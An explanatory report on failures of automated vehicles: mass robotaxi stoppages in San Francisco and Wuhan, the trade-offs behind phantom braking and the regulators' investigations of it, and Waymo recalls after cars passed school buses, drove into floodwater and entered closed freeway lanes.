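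The blackout caused much of that work. Emergency operators took 3,978 calls, about 40 per cent more than on an average day, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with an average of 507. Firefighters were freeing people from lifts and answering alarms that the power cut had set off. A blocked street causes longer delays on such a day, because fewer spare crews are available to send by another route.

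Emergency staff can call a hotline to ask Waymo to move a car, for example one blocking an ambulance. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. At a hearing of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said that the surge in requests from cars, which had left cars stopped in traffic, had also delayed answers on the hotline.

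SFMTA describes an earlier failure on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message. The blackout therefore made an existing weakness worse.

When a car blocks a fire crew, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. A remote worker may then be able to move the car, or may release it so a firefighter can drive it away. Each of these steps takes someone away from the emergency. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand during the blackout, while the city counted at least four. Waymo may not have been told about every case.

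### Wuhan: when the whole fleet stops at once

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters that at least 100 cars were affected. There were no reports of a power cut that could have turned off the city's traffic lights.

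Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Passengers could open the doors but were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) cites WIRED's count of at least three accidents, and online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stationary robotaxis.

Police blamed a "system malfunction" but did not explain the term. Messages inside the cars differed on the cause. One passenger's screen showed "Driving system malfunction" and a promise that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Another passenger, whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, told the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that an automated announcement gave a "network issue"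 as the cause. In Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang also quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University. Zhu thinks a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central system is more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together.

Later Chinese reports present this as fact. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (July 2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud, the remote servers that support the fleet, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. The article names no source. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (August 2026) instead describes a fault in the cloud system itself. A second mobile network might help if the cars could not reach working servers, but not if the servers themselves failed. The lost connection remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation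 until Baidu or the investigators publish a technical account.

If this explanation is right, Wuhan is a clear case of a mass stall without distribution shift. The roads had not changed, and more training data would not have helped. The passenger on the ring road said his car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency service responded. So that car, at least, could still move, and it is unclear why it had not pulled over sooner.

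A central system can also make many cars fail at once. In an invented example, each of 1,000 cars is without a connection for 0.1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, one car on average is cut off at any moment, and the chance of ten or more at once is about one in ten million. If all the cars instead depend on one server that is down for 0.1 per cent of the time, the average is still one car, but all 1,000 fail together for nearly nine hours a year. The reliability of a typical car is the same in both cases, but only the server failure could stop enough cars at once to block a city's ring road.

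A Level 4 car that loses its connection to staff could in principle finish the trip, because it does not need them to steer it. But if it then met a police officer or had a crash, staff could not help it or speak to the passengers. Pulling off at the next safe place is a compromise, but the car's software must be able to find such a place unaided. Stopping in the lane is the easiest option to program, and it can still count as a minimal risk condition under the SAE definition.

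Smith has argued for several years that this definition needs a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. He suggests that if a car waiting for remote help pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, its system is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4, even though a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

### Why outsiders rarely learn the cause

Smith wrote about the San Francisco blackout before Waymo had explained why its cars stopped, so he could only suggest possible causes. The power cut might have taken down the mobile network, preventing advice from reaching the cars. Staff might have sent advice that the cars' own safety checks rejected. Or there might have been too many requests and a poor system for handling them. Each problem needs a different repair, but all three would have looked the same in videos of the stationary cars. In a post on 23 December,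 Waymo pointed to a backlog of requests but did not rule out that some cars had also rejected advice.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024) requires driverless car companies to report each stoppage in passenger service that lasts two minutes or more, and monthly totals and averages for those that last 30 seconds or more.

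For each long stop, a company must report the time, the exact place and whether the car was blocking a travel lane, a crossing, a fire station or the path of an emergency vehicle. It must also say whether a passenger was aboard and whether someone had to come and move the car. The commission's minimum list does not include why the car stopped. Its staff originally proposed requiring a written description of every case in which a car reached a minimal risk condition, which might have included the reason.

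Waymo, Zoox and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had wanted to report only cars that needed manual retrieval, because many other stops do not indicate a problem. Under that rule, the blackout would have produced about 64 entries instead of 1,593. San Francisco wanted information about every request for remote assistance, which would have shown the backlog directly.

The commission's rule can make the problem look larger or smaller than it was. The clock starts when the car first stops, even if it stopped for an ordinary reason, so a car that waits 90 seconds at a red light and then 40 seconds for advice has made a reportable stop of 130 seconds. Waymo adds that without a manual review it is not always certain that a car needed the help it received. But a car that blocks a dark junction for 90 seconds does not appear among the individual reports. The taxi drivers' alliance argues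 that these shorter stops can also cause long tailbacks and accidents.

The public does not see the detailed reports on Waymo's cars because the company claims they are confidential. At a meeting with the commission on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to disclose even the number of stops during the blackout. It released the total three weeks later but said it still considered the quarterly reports confidential. SFMTA complains that the city therefore cannot see how long the cars were stopped, or whether they stopped near fire stations and tram lines. It asked the commission to reject the confidentiality claims quickly, since similar disputes with ride-hailing companies have lasted more than a decade.

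At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had relative to its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. It had published national staffing figures only weeks earlier, but these do not show how many people were on duty the evening of the blackout.

### What the authorities asked for

San Francisco's proposals deal mainly with preparation. The city asked state regulators to require every robotaxi company to have an emergency plan that suits the size of its fleet and is updated as the fleet grows. Companies would have to consult local agencies about the plans, give them data on the number, length and location of stops, and test the plans with them, first on paper and then on the road if a city asks. The city finds that companies currently cooperate best when they are waiting for a permit.

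The taxi drivers' alliance wants the state to limit the number of driverless cars because it says the technology cannot yet cope with disasters. It also worries about future cars without steering wheels, which firefighters could not drive out of the way. Waymo, however, told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue to address in these proceedings, because the company had already identified improvements.

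Waymo and the city agreed at the hearing that first responders are moving too many disabled cars. The supervisors asked Waymo to work with the county on rules for emergency communication as part of a federally funded project. Before the blackout, Smith and fellow scholar Matt Wansley had called for such planning to cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and streets blocked by robotaxis.

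After the Wuhan outage, China went further and restricted the whole industry by halting new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Existing fleets kept operating, and some grew. Pony.ai, a Baidu competitor, went from 1,446 vehicles at the end of March to 1,975 at the end of June, according to Báo Mới's *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện*. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported on 23 July that authorisations were in force again. By 3 August, Apollo Go was back in three districts of Wuhan after a break of about four months.

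In June, officials completed a draft of a mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. According to 数智研究社, it would require a car to respond sensibly using its own onboard system, rather than rely on remote staff, when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. Such a rule would directly address the suspected failure in Wuhan. It would also be relevant to the stoppages in San Francisco, where cars with a working connection waited at junctions because staff were slow to answer.

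China published the final standard on 4 August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. A Baidu company helped draft it, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The standard requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and sets conditions for when and how it must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The ministry's summary, given at greater length in IT之家's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布*, does not mention lost connections or remote assistance, so it is unclear whether the final standard kept the clause from the June draft.

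## Why do automated cars brake for hazards that are not there?

Phantom braking is sudden braking for a hazard that does not exist or does not require braking. It happens in robotaxis and in ordinary cars with driver assistance. While a car waiting at a dark junction for an answer from remote staff mostly delays other people, one that brakes sharply on a clear motorway may leave the driver behind only a second or two to react.

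Engineers have to choose how certain a car's software must be of a hazard before the car brakes. Requiring near certainty would almost eliminate phantom braking, but the car would then hit some real hazards. A lower threshold would prevent some of those collisions but cause more false alarms.

### How sure should the car be?

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that the car will hit something unless it brakes. Let M be the cost of not braking for a real hazard and F the cost of braking for nothing. On average, carrying on costs pM and braking costs (1 − p)F, if we ignore the small cost of braking when it is necessary. The car should brake when

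pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as harmful as braking needlessly (an invented figure), the car should brake whenever the probability that the hazard is real exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. It should therefore brake even when the hazard is almost certainly imaginary.

F, the harm from braking needlessly, depends on who is behind. With a motorcyclist close to the rear bumper, needless hard braking might do 100 times as much harm, which raises the threshold for braking to 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. F also depends on how hard the car brakes. Easing off does little harm, so a car can slow gently on weak evidence and brake hard only if the evidence gets stronger.

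M depends partly on who is driving. A driver who supervises a driver-assistance system may brake when the system does not, so engineers can justify a higher braking threshold for it than for a robotaxi. The driver can also cancel a false alarm by pressing the accelerator, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do.

The rule works only if p is roughly right, which it may not be in an unfamiliar scene. If the software estimates a 30 per cent chance that a shadow is a solid object, the car will brake, however carefully the engineers weighed the consequences.

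### Why most alarms can be false

Real hazards are rare and the software checks for them constantly, so even a very low rate of false alarms can make most braking false. Suppose a car makes ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, and raises a false alarm in one check per million. It then brakes for a hazard that is not there about once every 28 hours. Suppose also that a real hazard comes up once in 1,000 hours and the car catches 99 per cent of them. In 1,000 hours, it brakes falsely 36 times and for a real hazard 0.99 times on average, so about 97 per cent of its braking is false.

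The table shows what happens at other thresholds, and all its figures are invented. It assumes that the software gives each scene a danger score, and that the scores of harmless and dangerous scenes follow two bell curves of equal width. The last column adds up the errors over 1,000 hours, counting each needless braking as 1 and each missed hazard as 1,000.

| False alarms per million checks | Hours between false brakings | Real hazards missed | Brakings that are false | Total cost |
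|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 362 |
| 1 | 28 | 1% | 97% | 46 |
| 0.1 | 278 | 3% | 79% | 34 |
| 0.01 | 2,778 | 7% | 28% | 71 |

Of these four thresholds, the one with 0.1 false alarms per million checks has the lowest total cost, yet about four in five of its brakings are false. At the strictest threshold, most brakings are justified, but the total cost doubles because the car misses more real hazards. If a missed hazard cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the best choice would be one false alarm per million checks. A well-chosen threshold can therefore still produce a high share of false brakings. To reduce both kinds of error at once, engineers have to make dangerous and harmless scenes easier to tell apart, for example with better sensors or training.

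Successive checks are not independent, because two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. A shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger several more, and the car brakes once for the whole run. If false alarms come in runs of ten, a rate of one per million checks means one braking about every 280 hours, rather than the 28 hours we get by counting each false alarm as a separate braking.

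This also limits what engineers gain by requiring a second check to confirm the first. If a false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of recurring at the next check, the second check prevents only about a tenth of false brakings. If the checks were independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row would be one in a trillion, and a car would brake falsely about once in 3,000 years of driving. Requiring more checks prevents more false brakings but delays braking for every real hazard.

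### Bridges, shadows and steam

Many car radars measure height poorly, so they can confuse a steel bridge over the road with a lorry parked beneath it. Both send back a strong echo, and the car approaches both at the same speed. Signs and metal plates can produce similar reflections. Engineers can program the software to ignore echoes from stationary objects at high speed, but it may then ignore the parked lorry too.

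An ordinary camera does not measure distance directly, so its software has to infer from the image whether a dark patch is a shadow or an object. Lidar pulses bounce off dense steam, and the resulting points can look like a solid surface.

An automated car may brake for a real vehicle because it wrongly predicts where that vehicle will go. An oncoming lorry on a bend briefly points at the car's lane, and a prediction that simply extends the lorry's heading puts it in the car's path. In other cases perception and prediction both work, but the map is wrong. If the map gives a motorway the speed limit of the slip road beside it, the car may slow from 110 kilometres per hour to 50 with nothing in front of it.

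New surroundings can make such triggers more common while the threshold stays the same. In the bell-curve example, suppose a car moves to a region where low sun and long shadows raise the danger scores of harmless scenes by half a standard deviation. False alarms rise from 1 to about 10.5 per million checks, so the car brakes needlessly every 2.6 hours instead of every 28. This fairly small covariate shift has a large effect because false alarms come from the far end of the curve.

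Learned shortcuts can have the same effect, as when a model in the *Fail2Drive* simulations slowed for road works in the next lane.

### Tesla's investigation, 2022 to 2026

Complaints about Tesla's driver assistance began to climb in November 2021. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), found that about a third of the sudden slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways, in situations such as an oncoming truck in the distance. The regulator does not verify owners' complaints, but it received far more about phantom braking in Teslas than in other makes.

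On 16 February, NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It cited 354 complaints, though it later put the count for that date at 314. Some owners reported that the car braked repeatedly during a single drive, as one would expect if the same kind of shadow or bridge kept triggering the braking. In a letter to the company on 4 May, NHTSA (2022) put the number of complaints at 758.

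The investigation ended on 29 June 2026 without a recall. By then it covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA (2026) had received 1,182 complaints directly and 25,731 reports from Tesla. After removing duplicates, it counted about 25,900, or roughly one for every 27 cars. The agency identified no collisions.

The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed. Losing 15 miles per hour in two seconds, the middle of both ranges, is a deceleration of about 0.34 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. When NHTSA (2024) later asked Zoox to count how often its cars braked hard, it set the threshold at 0.4 g. The drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane that could have caused the braking, and many reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the system, and the cars did not stop completely or leave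 their lane.

Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in the company's data matched this change, but it did not conclude that the switch had caused the braking. Removing a sensor could make real hazards harder to distinguish from false ones, which would mean more false alarms, more missed hazards or both at any threshold. Complaints rose and fell with publicity, including news of the investigation, so their number is a poor measure of how often the cars braked.

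Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA does not specify whether these figures include reports made only to Tesla. The updates probably helped, though some owners may also have stopped reporting the problem. The agency closed the case because it saw little danger to drivers, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

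### When the "hazard" is behind the car

Cruise's robotaxis drove on city streets, where cyclists and motorcyclists were often close by. On 12 December 2022, NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation into Cruise cars braking hard or becoming immobilised, and estimated the fleet at 242 vehicles. The agency had reports of two injuries in three rear-end crashes, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

By the time the case closed on 20 August 2024, it covered 1,194 vehicles and 7,632 hard brakings. NHTSA (2024) selected these brakings by measures such as deceleration and did not judge whether each was appropriate, so some may have been responses to real hazards. The agency concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, or about one for every 763 hard brakings. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. None of the immobilised cars the agency reviewed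 had led to a crash or injury.

In a software recall filed on 9 August 2024, Cruise said its cars could brake unexpectedly for three reasons: they could mispredict the path of someone following closely, their sensors could lose precision when that person came very near, or they could react wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. Braking in response to a vehicle close behind can cause a rear-end collision. Cruise disagreed that the recall was necessary but filed it to resolve an investigation, Insurance Journal reported.

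In the chronology filed with its recall, Zoox describes two crashes in April 2024 in which its test cars braked unnecessarily or too hard. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the Zoox car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car.

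NHTSA noted that in both crashes, the car braked for a road user whose front was not ahead of the car's own. People behind could not reasonably anticipate such braking. NHTSA also said that both crashes happened in daylight and within the system's operational design domain, so neither darkness nor use outside the permitted conditions can explain them. Each car had a safety driver, but hard braking can cause a crash before the driver can cancel it.

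NHTSA opened its investigation of Zoox's cars on 10 May 2024. The investigation first covered 500 vehicles, according to Claims Journal, but the final count was 258. By the time it closed on 31 March 2025, NHTSA (2025) had found that the cars had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, three of whom were hurt.

Zoox filed a recall on 13 March 2025 for software released before 5 November 2024. In the recall notice, NHTSA (2025) gives two examples of what could set off the braking: a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Zoox had already updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless fleet by 7 November. Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024. Its preliminary view was that neither was a defect, because such situations were unlikely and the harm was slight.

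| Company | Investigation | Vehicles at the close | Crashes linked to braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | February 2022 to June 2026 | 695,000 | 0 | No recall |
| Cruise | December 2022 to August 2024 | 1,194 | 10 | Software recall |
| Zoox | May 2024 to March 2025 | 258 | 4 | Software recall |

The table does not rank the three systems. Tesla's drivers could override the braking within moments, and most complaints about Tesla came from highways, where few cyclists ride just behind a car. The agency also had detailed records of hard braking from Cruise and Zoox, while its evidence on Tesla was largely owners' reports.

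### Injured test drivers

Sudden braking can also injure people inside the car. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported that workplace injury records from Waymo's and Zoox's test operations listed at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025, most from hard braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for unexplained reasons.

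Some of these cases look like phantom braking. Zoox drivers described cars braking for nonexistent debris, and in at least two other Waymo incidents the car braked for no clear reason. But another Waymo driver took 175 days off after the car braked hard for children in its path. Hard braking can injure people even when it is the right response, and the simple rule above does not account for those injuries.

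Zoox's cars also brake abruptly when the automated system shuts down because of an internal problem, which the company's drivers call a "nogo" event. This may happen even when the road is empty and the software has correctly judged it to be, so changing the threshold for what counts as a hazard would not prevent the braking.

Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, more than a year after the recall. The company says it fixed the defect covered by the recall. Both can be true, because the recall covered particular situations and the drivers complained about hard braking in general.

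Without the number of injuries per mile in each city, the injury records are weak evidence that distribution shift causes false alarms. Injuries rose as the companies moved into new cities, which could mean that unfamiliar streets caused more false alarms, but the companies also drove more test miles, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*. The most reports came from Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, which are among the largest established markets.

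### Tempe: when the car waited to be sure

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these several times. After each change, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along a lane. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

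Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake. Uber had built in a one-second delay, called "action suppression", to keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds were left. The system was designed not to brake at full force when that could no longer prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

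A rough calculation suggests how much the delay mattered. At about 43 miles per hour, or 19 metres per second, the car was some 23 metres away when the software recognised the danger. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, its speed on reaching her would have been

√(19² − 2 × 7 × 23) ≈ 6 metres per second,

or about 14 miles per hour. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the real figure would have been somewhat higher. On the other hand, the car would have taken about 0.6 seconds longer to reach her, and she might have walked clear.

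The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the delay, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. The Board also criticised Uber's safety management and its supervision of operators. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. In effect, the company accepted a high risk of missed hazards because it counted on the operator to catch them. It later removed the delay.

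### What one braking does to the traffic behind

Even when nobody crashes, a braking car forces the drivers behind it to slow down too. Suppose a car slows by 10 miles per hour for a shadow. The tenth car behind it slows by 26 miles per hour if each car slows by 10 per cent more than the one in front, but by only 3.5 if each slows by 10 per cent less. Engineers call a line of cars "string stable" if a slowdown does not grow as it passes from car to car.

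Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set time gap to the vehicle in front, can make a slowdown either grow or shrink. A simple version sets the acceleration to

k₁(s − τv) + k₂(u − v),

where s is the gap in metres, v the car's own speed, u the speed of the vehicle in front and τ the desired time gap. k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly the car responds to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. If the system responds without any delay, a line of such cars is string stable when

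k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2.

With the invented values k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.4, a time gap of 1.5 seconds gives about 1.4, so slowdowns can grow, whereas a gap of 2.2 seconds gives about 2.2, so they do not. A car that follows closely has to brake harder to restore its gap, and the car behind must then respond to that braking.

In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2020), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues drove seven 2018 car models behind a lead vehicle for more than 1,200 miles in total and fitted a mathematical model to each one's response. All seven were string unstable, meaning that a slowdown grows as it passes back through a line of such cars. They then tested one of the car models in a line of identical cars. A slowdown of 6 miles per hour at the front grew to 25 miles per hour further back, and the last car's cruise control switched itself off.

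Phantom braking could therefore force a harder slowdown several cars back than directly behind the braking car. In the Tesla investigation, the regulator considered the distance between the braking car and the vehicle following it, but its closing document does not discuss traffic further back. A driver who brakes hard in the eighth car cannot know that a Tesla started the slowdown.

Automated cars can also absorb slowdowns. In *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018) had more than 20 cars drive round a circular single-lane track. Although nothing blocked the track, small differences in speed grew into waves of slowing or stopping and then speeding up again. The researchers then controlled one car's speed to keep it close to the traffic's average. The gap in front of it shrank when the cars ahead slowed and grew when they sped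 up. The waves faded, drivers braked less often, and fuel consumption fell by up to about 40 per cent.

On the track, nobody could overtake or change lanes. On a motorway, other drivers might move into the gap that the controlled car needs to absorb a slowdown. The car would then have to drop back and open another gap.

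## Why do they sometimes drive on where they should stop?

Driverless cars also make the opposite mistake to phantom braking. They have driven past school buses, into floodwater and through lines of traffic cones. In several cases the car detected the bus, the water or a police officer and correctly slowed or stopped, but then drove on.

Some of these failures involve concept shift, in which the right response to a familiar scene changes. A car can usually go ahead in an empty lane, but not when the police have closed it. In other cases, two of the car's rules conflicted and the software followed the wrong one.

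Most of the public evidence comes from software recalls. US law requires a company to file a recall when it finds a safety defect, even if it has already repaired every car. Waymo filed one after its cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers in at least seven low-speed crashes, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. A recall notice gives the company's own account of the fault and the repair. Outsiders usually learn only from later incidents whether the repair worked.

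### School buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a car out of the way of "priority vehicles", including buses. A version released on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With that version, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to get it out of the way.

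A car might have a rule to move aside whenever it estimates more than a 50 per cent chance that it is blocking a bus. When a school bus is letting children off, the old prediction program puts that chance at 20 per cent and the new one puts it at 60, so the car now moves aside. These figures are invented, but they show how new output from one program can change the car's behaviour even when the rule, the street and the law stay the same.

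In this case, a rule against blocking buses made cars drive off when they should have stayed stopped. Such a rule makes sense after incidents like those in San Francisco, where stationary Waymo cars held up buses and trams.

Waymo traced the fault in October and repaired all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Its chief safety officer said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models* (2025).

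But the incidents continued. The Austin school district had listed 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still crossing the road. At least five came after Waymo had told the district about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of those five may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update, but that cannot explain all of the later increase. The totals rose from 20 in Austin and six in Atlanta on 5 December (CBS News, *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*) to 23 and nine by late January (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

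Waymo's explanation may not cover all the earlier incidents either. Atlanta's first six cases began in May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so at least one seems to have happened before the August release. In the incident that led to the first federal investigation, the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and passed in front of it, according to NHTSA. The stop arm on a US school bus is on the left, so the car may have had a poor view of it. If so, removing the conflict with the priority-vehicle rule would not have helped.

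NHTSA opened a second investigation in November 2026, into the repair, covering 2,895 cars. The agency noted that most of the incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

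Both statements can be true if later updates succeeded where the first one had not. How much the lack of citations proves depends on how many buses the cars met and how often an illegal pass leads to a citation. If the true rate of illegal passes is r, the chance of seeing none in n encounters is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a rough upper limit for r:

r ≈ 3 / n.

Waymo said in January that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. If that means 2,000 a week, and there were 20 school weeks between March and November, the cars had 40,000 encounters in that period. If every illegal pass led to a citation, the upper limit would be 3 in 40,000, or about one pass in 13,000 encounters. If only one pass in ten led to a citation, the limit would be one in 1,300, which still allows one or two illegal passes a week. Some passes do go without a citation, including the first one that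 Waymo linked to the August release, on 22 September 2025.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car was going more slowly than usual and gives the speed limit as 40 miles per hour, though some reports say the car entered the water at about that speed.

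The perception system had therefore worked at least in part. According to the filing, the defect is that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. Waymo does not explain why the software was designed, or had learned, to respond this way.

Slowing down is often a good response to weak evidence of a hazard, but it helps less with floodwater, because the depth is hard to judge from the surface. A car that approaches slowly may have hardly a better estimate of the depth when its front wheels reach the water than it had 50 metres earlier. Unless it can measure the depth in some other way, it has to decide whether to stop while the depth is still uncertain.

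Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. These restrictions did not change what a car would do if it met deep water, so they depended on Waymo knowing in advance where the water would be. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and Waymo was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall in May.

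About a month after the San Antonio incident, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. Waymo then suspended its service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The company had believed it could fix the software without interrupting the service. The first restrictions were clearly not enough. It is less clear whether the Atlanta cars detected the water and drove on, as in San Antonio, or failed to recognise it.

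### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, starting in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Over the following year, its cars entered closed ramps or lanes at least 24 times. The dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), except those in October and November, which come from accounts of a later recall, 26E086, in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

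| Date in 2026 | Cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past a ramp closure sign into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Did the same in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Drove through roadworks marked off with cones |

After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to identify closures. The roadworks in Phoenix had been planned, so the company could in principle have given its cars this information before they set out.

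Better advance information did not prevent the incidents in May. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car that gives too much weight to other hazards might detect the cones correctly but steer between them to get away from merging traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, described construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up.

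Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 cars. The software update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down if it might already be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closed zone. The slowing and the remote help matter only once a car is already in the wrong place, so Waymo apparently did not expect the improved recognition to be perfect.

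The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Waymo finished installing the update four days later. The company counted no more incidents until October. On 6 November, after eight of these new incidents, it tightened its limits on freeway driving so the cars would encounter fewer closures. Three more cars drove through coned-off lanes on 9 November, despite the update and the new limits.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, describes an incident on 5 November in which three Waymo cars entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame. This was probably separate from the three-car incident of 9 November. Rivers also places the Burlingame incident one day before a police encounter on 6 November, and Infobae reports that the incidents of 9 November came three days after Waymo changed its limits. If the recall is complete, the Burlingame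 cars are three of the eight counted in it up to 6 November, but Rivers and Infobae give only the total for that period, not the individual dates.

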